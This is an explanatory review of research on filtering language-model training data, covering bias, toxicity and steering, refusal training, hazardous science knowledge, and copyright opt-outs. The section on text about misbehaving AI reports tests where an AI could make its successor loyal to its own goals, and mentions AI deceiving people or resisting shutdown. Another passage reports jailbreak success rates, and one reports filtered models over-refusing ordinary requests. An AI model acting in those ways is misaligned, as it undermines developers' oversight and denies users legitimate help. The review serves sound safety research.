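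Bias here means how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype. Dropping the toxic sentences reduced this bias considerably and made the model slightly worse at language tests. Dropping non-toxic sentences, as a control, made it worse by about the same amount but didn't reduce the bias as much. The control was needed because models that do better on language tests also tend to score as more biased, so a filter could appear to reduce bias just by making the model worse.

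In the same study, words for men were twice as common in the text as words for women. When Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, the model became clearly less biased. Adding the same number of random duplicates had only a small effect. This is fairly direct evidence that gender imbalance in text affects a language model, although no filter had caused the imbalance.

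In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, removing toxic text made a model less biased, while in Welbl and colleagues' experiment it made models worse at predicting text by and about minorities. These results are compatible because, if many of the sentences that mention a minority are insults, deleting them can weaken the stereotypes a model learns and also leave it with fewer examples of words used by that minority. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test dialects, so their models may have had this problem too.

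Veloso and colleagues found a hint of a tradeoff between avoiding stereotypes about queer people and predicting queer slang. They tested 25 models with about a billion parameters each, which other researchers had trained on different mixtures of data. They measured how strongly each model favoured the stereotypes and how well it predicted slang they had collected. The less biased models tended to predict the slang less well, but the correlation was weak (−0.34), and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.67 to 0.07, includes zero. The mixtures also differed in much more than filtering, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a filter was responsible.

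The tradeoff may be avoidable. When Veloso and colleagues further trained another model on their harmless examples, its bias fell for every queer community they tested. It also became better at predicting the slang, as expected, since the training examples came from the same collection as the test. This suggests that a developer could both remove hostile text about a group and add text by its members.

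Researchers have still done little to test whether filtering training data skews a language model's behaviour. Of these experiments, only Welbl and colleagues' 2021 study trained models on filtered text and compared dialects. Its models were tiny by current standards, and it relied mainly on loss. None of the experiments tested whether models trained on filtered text gave worse answers to people who write in African American English, which is what matters most to those users.

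## Does removing toxic text make a model harder to control?

Filtering toxic text is usually only a first step in making a model polite. In *post-training*, a shorter stage after the main training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and avoid insults. They may also want the model to screen other people's comments. If post-training and screening depend on what the model learns from toxic text, removing that text also affects how well developers can control the model.

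Both sides of this debate accept that post-training tends to hide toxic behaviour without erasing it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is better to stop a model from learning the behaviour at all, because then a hostile user has nothing to bring back. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that if the knowledge will survive anyway, the model should have a clear concept of toxicity that post-training can act on.

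### Worse at spotting toxicity

The early evidence comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They used Perspective API to score a version of C4 built without its blocklist, removed text that scored above a threshold, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They tried five thresholds, which kept between 98% and 61% of the data. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it told them apart.

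The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores, identified toxic text best on every test. The strictest ordinary filter also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average, although the questions were unrelated to toxicity.

A smaller training set might explain some of this but probably not all of it, because a filter for text quality removed more than half the data and improved identification of toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents were longer and scored higher for quality than others, partly because many books contain swearing and sex. When they removed books from another training collection, toxic output fell by 6.2% and identification by 1.3%. A toxicity filter may therefore cause some of the harm by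 removing well-written text.

The labelled examples didn't make up for the missing text, so a developer can't count on a little extra training to repair the loss. But the experiment didn't test whether the filtered models were harder to make polite.

### Adding posts from 4chan

Li and colleagues tested that directly. Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, they define its *entanglement* as

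E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with rudeness in fictional dialogue. Shifting the activations 10 units away from toxicity also shifts them 8 units away from rudeness, so the model loses some of its ability to write a quarrel. With an entanglement of 0.1, the unwanted shift would be only 1 unit.

In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that the features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled. As they added more examples of these features, the entanglement fell towards the other features' level of about 0.8. If toxicity behaves the same way, a filter that makes toxic text rare also makes toxicity harder to adjust separately.

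They then trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained two models at each 4chan share from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points. To see how distinctly the models represented toxicity, they trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of each attention head (a component that combines information from different tokens). The average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan data than with none. But more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because *steering*, the main method they tested, shifts the activations of only the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

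The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. The two toxicity columns give Perspective API scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
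| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan data made the unsteered model more toxic. At every steering strength, though, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model. Steered models trained on more 4chan data were more toxic than the 10% model, but still less toxic than the steered clean model.

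Comparing rows with the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 10% model's predictions more. It is fairer to compare rows with similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 10% model with weak steering produced less toxic text than the clean model with strong steering, and had a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering were about equal in both toxicity and loss. The advantage is therefore large on ToxiGen and small or absent on RealToxicityPrompts, depending on how much steering the developer uses.

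Other methods gave mixed results. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, left the clean model with a ToxiGen score of 38.9 and the 10% model with 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left them almost the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a gap that could be due to chance.

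These experiments added concentrated abuse to a cleaned dataset, whereas a filter removes toxic pages from a mixed one. In Longpre and colleagues' version of C4, only 5% of the data scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Keeping those pages might do less to make a model easier to control later than adding 10% 4chan data did.

### Training against toxic words

Coalson and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training token raised the probability of toxic continuations compared with harmless ones. In a first test, deleting the half of the data with the highest plain influence scores had lowered toxicity by only a third and raised perplexity by 21%. They therefore kept the documents and trained the model to give a lower probability to the worst 2% of tokens.

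The paper's experiments used models with up to a billion parameters, each trained on a billion tokens of web text. Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, and the prompt's score was the highest toxicity among them, from 0 to 1. The average for Pythia-1B, one of the larger models, was 0.585 with ordinary training, 0.375 after filtering out toxic documents, and 0.118 with the paper's method. Post-training with DPO lowered that last figure to 0.097, so it still worked on a model that had learned to avoid toxic text. On another model of similar size, however, DPO raised the score slightly, from 0.127 to 0.133. The paper's method also made Pythia-1B worse at ordinary prediction, with a perplexity of 22.2 instead of 18.7.

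This is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues than it seems, because the model did train on toxic text and learned from it which words to avoid. The model evidently still encoded the distinction between toxic and harmless prompts. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in its activations that separated the two, and when they shifted the activations backwards along it, toxicity rose to the maximum.

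Their plain toxicity filter is closer to what developers do. It beat DPO applied to the unfiltered Pythia-1B, which scored 0.437. However, the filter had an advantage because it used the same classifier that scored the results. They didn't apply DPO to the filtered model, so the results don't show whether filtering made post-training less effective.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

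Refusal may depend less on having seen the flagged data. Rathi and Radford tested this with their largest models (1.8 billion parameters), after filtering had removed much of their medical knowledge. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions that people commonly type into search engines and to answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

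One model was trained on data in which a blank marker replaced each medical token. It refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. A second model was trained with medical tokens left in as context, but it wasn't trained to predict them. It refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model.

Filtering whole documents had a worse result, with the model refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A plausible reason is that document filtering leaves many scattered medical passages in the data, which blurs the boundary between known and unknown subjects. The problem was smaller when Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, so part of the failure may come from how the model learned to phrase refusals.

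Since no refusal rate can exceed 100%, the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the medical questions. It evidently had too little refusal training to refuse reliably, and more might have closed the gap. The experiment shows that a model can be easier to train to refuse questions on a topic it knows little about, but it doesn't show that a model that knows the topic can't be trained to refuse them.

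Rathi and Radford argue that their result is compatible with the findings on toxicity. A model without medical training can recognise a medical question because words such as "catheter" are unfamiliar to it. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words, so the model has to judge how they are used, which is harder than telling trained words from untrained ones. For example, "People like you should go back where you came from" contains no word that a filter would remove from the rest of the data.

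They tested this explanation with linear classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But in small models with 61 million parameters, filtering made it much harder for the classifiers to tell neurology texts from infectious disease texts. If a filter had removed both subjects, a developer would have trouble making the model refuse questions about viruses but answer questions about strokes.

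### Text about misbehaving AI

Some developers worry that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems will imitate those systems. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. One version trained on data with most text about AI removed. Others trained on unfiltered data plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the total. All versions then went through the same post-training.

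The test used 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 scenarios that the invented documents also covered. In tests after post-training, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
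|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 7% |

Filtering lowered the rate of bad choices, and post-training didn't reverse that. Post-training did narrow the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to 6, partly because the unfiltered model had more room to improve. With a prompt that only called the model an AI assistant, the gap was 10 points.

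The third row seems to support Li and colleagues, and *Alignment Pretraining* suggests the same explanation. The model with extra examples of bad behaviour started out worst but ended up better than the filtered one. However, when similar documents appeared only in the last tenth of the main training, the rate after post-training was 42%, worse than with unfiltered data alone. Each mixture had only one training run, so it isn't clear which result is the exception. Only a small part of the post-training data concerned safety, and that part dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, not with AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the filtered model would respond to training aimed at those faults.

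Before post-training, the filtered model chose manipulative, narcissistic or callous answers on a personality test more often than the unfiltered one. This was probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to chance. Post-training removed most of the differences.

### Labels instead of deletion

A developer can also keep bad text and mark it as bad. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores training text for safety, rewrites harmful text with added context, adds examples of refusals, and tags harmful passages so that developers can later use the tags to steer the model's output.

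Li and colleagues tested two simpler labelling methods from earlier work. One adds a toxicity score to the training text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether a post is toxic. The developer then prompts the model with the label for harmless text. Even on the clean data, these labels cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts the scores fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, so the benefit was mostly limited to one set of prompts.

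The documents about well-behaved AI in *Alignment Pretraining* often described an AI system considering a harmful action and explained why it chose another. Adding these documents to unfiltered data worked far better than filtering alone. After post-training, filtering the data as well made little further difference.

### Which flagged data later control needs

The case for keeping flagged data is strongest when the data is toxic text and either the model has to recognise toxicity in other people's writing or developers plan to use steering or DPO. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan data, but that figure comes from one small model and one very toxic source. For DPO, 15% did about as well. A developer who only wants less toxic output can still get it by filtering, but may lose some of the improvement that post-training could have added.

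If a filter removes a technical subject thoroughly, the model doesn't seem to need training on that subject to refuse all questions about it. It probably does need that training to answer some questions and refuse others. This matters for subjects such as virology, where the same knowledge can help a doctor or someone planning an attack.

Models don't appear to need text about misbehaving AI, though the evidence so far comes from one family of models and multiple-choice questions. Including examples of AI behaving well mattered more than removing examples of it misbehaving. The good examples often included a temptation to misbehave, so the experiments can't show whether a model could learn to resist that temptation without ever reading about it.

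## Does removing hazardous knowledge cost a model its benign science?

A virologist developing a vaccine needs some of the same facts as a terrorist trying to spread a virus. Deleting text that could help the terrorist from a model's training data may therefore make the model less useful to the virologist, and perhaps to biologists and chemists in general. Four research groups have trained models without such text, or without a harmless stand-in for it, and tested what else the models lost. They found at most small losses in closely related subjects and almost none in distant ones. But their models were small by current standards, and most of their tests were exam questions. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has argued that filtering out enough text to matter would make models much less useful for science.

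### Four experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford's models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content instead and tried to keep the models' knowledge of biology.

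In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to guess hidden ones. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein.

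| Experiment | What the filter removed | Share removed | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents with at least two terms from a list | 8.42% of documents in the main stage, 9.36% or 4.96% in the final stage | Repeats of the remaining text, plus harmless science documents in one version |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents that a classifier scored as harmful | Not given | New documents from a larger pool |
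| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens or whole medical documents | 3% to 50% of tokens, depending on the threshold | For tokens, nothing: they stayed as context or became blanks |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 0.11% to 4.77% of sequences | Repeats of the remaining sequences |

All four groups compared each filtered model with one trained in the same way on unfiltered data, so any differences come from the data.

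### How much hazardous knowledge the filters removed

The losses in benign science have to be weighed against the drop in hazardous knowledge, because an ineffective filter can easily avoid side effects. Both weapons experiments measured that drop with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could be a step towards building weapons but isn't dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

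Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 33.7% and their filtered model 30.8%. They call this a 33% cut, although the score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

of that lead, so it lost a third. As a share of the raw score, the fall is only 9%.

On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues got a cut of 50% with one filter and 42% with another. They had first dropped 405 questions, almost a third of the biology test, because three other models could all answer them from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and in that version one of the filters brought the score down to chance.

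### Distant subjects

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics. The mathematics scores were noisy, falling at some filter thresholds and rising at others. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss in sciences other than biology and medicine, or in subjects outside science.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering's effect on loss was close to zero. Passing such a test is stronger evidence than finding no significant drop in performance, because a noisy test can miss a real drop. On 3,000 non-viral proteins held out of training, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 in either direction, which is less than a 1% change in perplexity. Their statistical test put the change within 0.02 of zero. The test accounts for variation between proteins but not between training runs, because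 they trained each model only once.

O'Brien and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. In each of two training stages, they removed either everything that matched the keyword list or only the matches that a classifier also flagged. The table shows all four combinations. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Hazardous biology | MMLU | LAMBADA |
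|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 44.92% | 47.08% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 43.21% | 47.29% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 44.82% | 54.05% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 43.91% | 51.81% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 43.16% | 48.86% |

The paper calls the second row the strong filter and the third row the weak filter. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, or 9% of the model's lead over chance. Lower scores in biology can't explain the whole drop, because MMLU's four biology subjects, including virology and medical genetics, make up only about 5% of its questions. Accuracy on those subjects would have had to fall by about 33 points, probably to below chance, to account for it all. The filter may also have lowered scores in anatomy and clinical medicine, which the paper counts as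 non-biology subjects.

Some of the fall may be due to chance. The model in the fourth row trained on more biology than the one in the third, but its MMLU score was 0.9 points lower. The LAMBADA score rose by 7 points under the weak filter, which is hard to attribute to deleting biology. The paper also reports a second set of scores in which the unfiltered model gets 45.70% on MMLU. By those figures, the weak filter lowered the MMLU score by about 1 point instead of 0.1. With this much variation, the scores can rule out a large loss in distant subjects but not a loss of about a point.

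### Closely related subjects

As Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, scores in chemistry and biology fell most. They found no significant drop in these subjects at the threshold they chose. But MMLU has only about 750 chemistry and biology questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A loss of 2 points could easily go undetected, and the score on hazardous knowledge fell by only 2.9 points.

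O'Brien and colleagues tested benign biology with the exam's roughly 450 high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous test. That makes sense for testing a filter, but it means their measure excludes the knowledge a vaccine researcher would be most likely to miss.

Rathi and Radford's largest models scored near chance on two medical exams after filtering. Filtering individual tokens also made them slightly worse at biology. Rathi and Radford classed immunology and human physiology as medicine, and the loss in biology would probably look larger if they had classed these subjects as biology.

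Maiwald and colleagues could filter more precisely because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. They tested filters that removed only some families of viruses, such as those that infect humans. In models with 650 million parameters, predictions got worse mainly for the removed families and changed little for the others. When predictions seemed to get worse for a family that was kept, that family usually had few test proteins, so the estimate was unreliable. A biologist who studies viruses that infect only bacteria would probably lose little from a filter for human viruses.

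The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and every protein that closely resembled one. Only 18% of the 2.36 million sequences it removed were viral, yet predictions about the non-viral proteins in the test barely worsened. Apparently the model could learn what it needed about them from the remaining 47 million sequences.

Filtering improved one result, the accuracy of *contact prediction* (working out which parts of a folded protein touch each other) on non-viral proteins. It rose by 0.73 percentage points in the models with 650 million parameters and by 0.60 points in those with 3 billion. On viral proteins, accuracy fell by 1.70 and 2.80 points, respectively. The gain is statistically significant across proteins, but again there was only one training run per model. Extra training on the remaining data is not a convincing explanation for the gain, because removing all viral proteins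 takes out less than 1% of the data.

### Most of the loss fell on one family of viruses

The intended losses were very uneven. In the largest protein model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 77.5% of the total damage to predictions across viral families with at least 20 test sequences. The filter also made the model worse at ranking the effects of mutations. Its rank correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

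Maiwald and colleagues point out that the unfiltered model predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so performance on retroviruses had the most room to fall. More generally, performance tended to fall further on families that the unfiltered model predicted better.

A developer who wants a larger effect on the target may delete more data, which could increase the side effects. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but in the models with 650 million parameters it damaged viral predictions only 1.6 times as much. The extra deletions did almost no harm to predictions for non-viral proteins. In text, where hazardous and harmless material is harder to separate, the same strategy could remove a lot of useful science for a small gain in safety.

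### What should replace the deleted text?

O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of the documents that their weak filter still removed from the final stage after the classifier's check. Some were relevant, such as a study of patients infected with the hepatitis B virus. Others had nothing to do with weapons, including an article on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied.

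Most of the documents that the filter removed in the final stage were scientific papers. That stage contained about 89 million documents, of which 31 million were papers. If nearly all of the 8.3 million documents that the strong filter removed were papers, it removed about a quarter of the papers. Repeating the remaining text then makes science a smaller share of the data, which could make a model worse at chemistry even if the filter removed no chemistry papers.

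The weak filter's harmless science replacements avoided much of this shift. The model trained with the weak filter scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained with the strong filter, almost matching the unfiltered model. But the weak filter also removed only about half as many documents in that stage, so the comparison can't show how much of the recovery came from the replacements.

Chen and colleagues replaced the removed documents with new ones instead of repeats, which keeps the filtered and unfiltered datasets the same size but doesn't necessarily preserve the balance of subjects. If the larger pool contains little harmless biology, the replacements will too.

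O'Brien and colleagues write in a summary of their work that they were surprised that removing about 10% of the training data did so little harm. They concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. In the paper itself, they are more cautious and warn that such large deletions could change a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

### Individual tokens or whole documents

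Filtering individual tokens keeps the ordinary text that a document filter deletes along with the medical content. If a travel diary includes the sentence "The doctor gave me penicillin, and we drove on through the snow," a token filter can remove "doctor" and "penicillin" and still let the model learn from the rest of the diary.

Rathi and Radford compared the two methods in models with 521 million parameters. They varied the thresholds and measured how well each model predicted medical and biological papers. When both methods worsened predictions of medical papers by the same amount, token filtering worsened predictions of biological papers less.

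In the largest models, document filtering and token filtering led to similar scores in biology and other subjects, but token filtering removed more medical knowledge. After document filtering, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering that replaced medical tokens with blanks, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

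Blanks also remove context for the ordinary words around them. If "penicillin" is missing, the model has less information for predicting "infection" or "allergic" later in the diary. Leaving the medical words visible as context avoids this, but the model may still learn something about how they are used.

Token filtering also needs a classifier that uses context. The word "virus" may refer to influenza or to malicious software, and a keyword list can't distinguish the two. Rathi and Radford used a classifier that combines the words before and after each token. When they randomly flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for this, but it also removes more benign text.

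Aggressive filtering thresholds hurt performance in every subject, though less in larger models. These thresholds remove nearly all the medical data but leave some of the biology data, and a large model can learn more from what is left.

### Wei's doubts and O'Brien's reply

In early 2026, Wei explained why Anthropic had decided that filtering wasn't the right way to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do in these areas, and that broader filters had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thought success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He wasn't sure that the lower risk would be worth the loss to beneficial research. He also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things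 up. He left open the possibility that it could work for subjects with few legitimate uses.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but said it left out too much to settle the question. He asked how much benign knowledge the filtered models had lost relative to hazardous knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or a more careful method. He also asked whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with related harmless ones, whether it had tested the models on exam questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run the broad experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

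The question about replacements came from his own project, where, he wrote, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge. Scores on hazardous knowledge had fallen close to chance without a notable loss in high-school and college biology. He agreed with Wei that crude filters would struggle to remove a narrow topic precisely.

To avoid part of the tradeoff, O'Brien also suggested that a developer could train one model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy further on the deleted text for biologists who register in advance. Most users would never notice the missing knowledge, and the scientists who need it could still get it. This would help a vaccine researcher at a known institute more than a student or an amateur who can't register.

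Wei published no figures, so nobody outside Anthropic can check how much science the broader filters removed. His account of the narrow filters is consistent with Chen and colleagues' published result, though he didn't say he was referring to it. Their model's exam score fell by 2.9 points, which is a third of the model's knowledge but a small change in its abilities.

O'Brien and Wei disagree largely because they had different goals. O'Brien wanted to show that a model with 7 billion parameters could do badly on an exam about hazardous biology and still pass one about ordinary biology. Wei asked whether filtering could stop a much more capable model, with search tools, from meaningfully helping someone build a weapon. That would probably take a much broader filter, which would remove more benign science.

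### Would a larger model lose more?

In two of the experiments, filtering had a stronger effect on the target subject in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found this in models of up to 3 billion parameters, while filtering had almost no effect on non-viral proteins at any size. The effect grows because unfiltered models improve at the target subject much more with size than filtered ones do. From the smallest model to the largest, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for those trained without viral proteins. On non-viral mutations, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

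Rathi and Radford saw the same trend up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that it may reverse. A capable enough model might learn a hazardous subject from the few examples that slip through the filter. The developer would then have to delete more data, and the model would lose more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. But such a model could also learn more from the remaining benign biology. None of the four experiments used a model large enough to show which effect is stronger.

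### Exams and research

School and college exams are probably the tests least likely to reveal a loss of benign science. Thousands of documents explain what mitochondria do, so a model will still be able to explain it after a filter has removed a tenth of them. But a method for growing a delicate type of cell may appear in only one paper, and if the filter removes that paper, the model loses the method completely. Researchers depend much more on such details than exam candidates do.

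Multiple-choice tests can also fail to detect knowledge a model has lost. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for such shortcuts in their test of hazardous knowledge, but they ran MMLU in its standard form. If MMLU's questions allow similar shortcuts, a filtered model could use them to answer some questions correctly after losing the relevant knowledge.

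The protein experiment came closest to testing real scientific work. It compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements from 186 experiments on mutated non-viral proteins, and found almost no loss. The experiments on language models included no comparable test. A useful test would be to ask filtered and unfiltered models to plan a vaccine study or find the error in a harmless laboratory protocol, then have biologists compare the answers.

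### How easily the subjects can be separated

Viral proteins are unusually easy to remove because each sequence comes with a label. Text about viruses isn't labelled this way, and one article may cover a disease, its treatment, its history and the techniques used to study it. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested several classifiers. A classifier that used a prompt describing what counted as harmful scored highest on test documents written by a language model. But when they combined it with their main classifier to filter real training data, hazardous knowledge increased slightly. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

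Even with perfect labels, some knowledge carries over from one subject to another. In the larger protein models, removing viral proteins hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus would function more than predictions of whether a mutated protein would stay stable. Stability depends largely on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn much about it from bacterial and animal proteins. Making the model bad at predicting the stability of viral proteins would probably require removing so much other data that its predictions for all proteins would suffer.

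The same problem limits narrow filters for text. In their survey of open problems, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for niche topics within them. A niche topic shares most of its ideas with the field around it, so a model can often piece together what is missing. They leave open whether filtering can remove dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Someone who defends a network needs to know how attackers get in, so a filter that removed that knowledge would also make the model worse at defence.

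## What does a model lose when copyrighted works are removed?

A copyright flag depends on who owns a text and what the owner allows, whereas a filter for hazardous biology flags a document because of its subject. Suppose a newspaper, a hospital and a government agency each publish a guide to diabetes. If the newspaper objects to AI training, the developer deletes its guide, along with its recipes, match reports and obituaries, but keeps the other two guides. The deletion removes a little text on many subjects, and similar text on each usually remains. But owners tend to protect works that professionals wrote and edited, so the remaining text may be worse written even where it covers the same facts.

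The loss should therefore depend on how much of a language or a field the objecting owners control.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if developers trained language models on their works. The government asked the National Library to find out how much those works contribute to the models. The library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. The rightsholders agreed to the research.

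*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a different collection of text. The smaller collection had 40 billion words of web pages, code, government documents and older books and newspapers. The larger had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from restricted books and 9 billion from restricted newspapers. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, which meant about three passes through the smaller collection and two through the larger.

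The model trained with the restricted works had a total score 6.7% higher over 28 tasks grouped into nine skills, so leaving them out lowered the score by 6.3%. About 15 billion of the extra words were foreign-language text and code that the researchers added to keep the balance of languages the same, so the difference isn't purely the effect of the restricted works.

To compare kinds of text, the researchers gave the model trained on the smaller collection another 10,000 steps of training on one kind of restricted work at a time.

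| Training data | Total score | Norwegian language | World knowledge | Variation and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | 414.0 | 38.3 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, then newspapers | 440.4 | 58.2 | 41.6 | 60.9 |
| The same, then non-fiction books | 427.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 60.1 |
| The same, then fiction books | 408.2 | 41.2 | 39.7 | 64.3 |
| Larger collection | 441.8 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 60.9 |

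Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4% and non-fiction by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. The gain from newspapers came mostly from translation and from the Norwegian-language tests, which cover commas, grammar and idioms. Scores for summarising, reading comprehension and common sense fell. Non-fiction left world knowledge almost unchanged, perhaps because the rest of the data also contains the facts tested. So the restricted works seem to have improved the models' Norwegian more than their knowledge of facts.

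The gains reported for single kinds of text are probably overstated. De la Rosa and colleagues didn't give any model 10,000 extra steps on the original mixture, so part of each gain may come from longer training. The order of training matters too. The model trained on newspapers last did much better on the Norwegian-language tests than the one trained on the larger collection, which contained the same newspapers.

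The result for fiction depends as much on the tests as on the novels. Training on fiction made the models' writing more varied, but none of the tasks involved writing a story, and the researchers call for new tests of creative writing and plot understanding.

The restricted works raised the total by only 0.6% when training started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. Mistral's earlier training may have left less to gain from any further text, or it may already have included similar works. Its developer hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell which.

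### Websites that opt out

In 2023, many publishers began blocking AI companies' crawlers through robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They removed every page whose site, in January 2025, blocked at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens. The mix of topics hardly changed, though the shares of news and technology shrank a little and the share of personal blogs grew.

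They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of each version. The average over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with the blocked sites and 42.8% without them. The filtered model leads only because of one test, Winogrande, and is 0.3 points behind when that test is excluded. Either way, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

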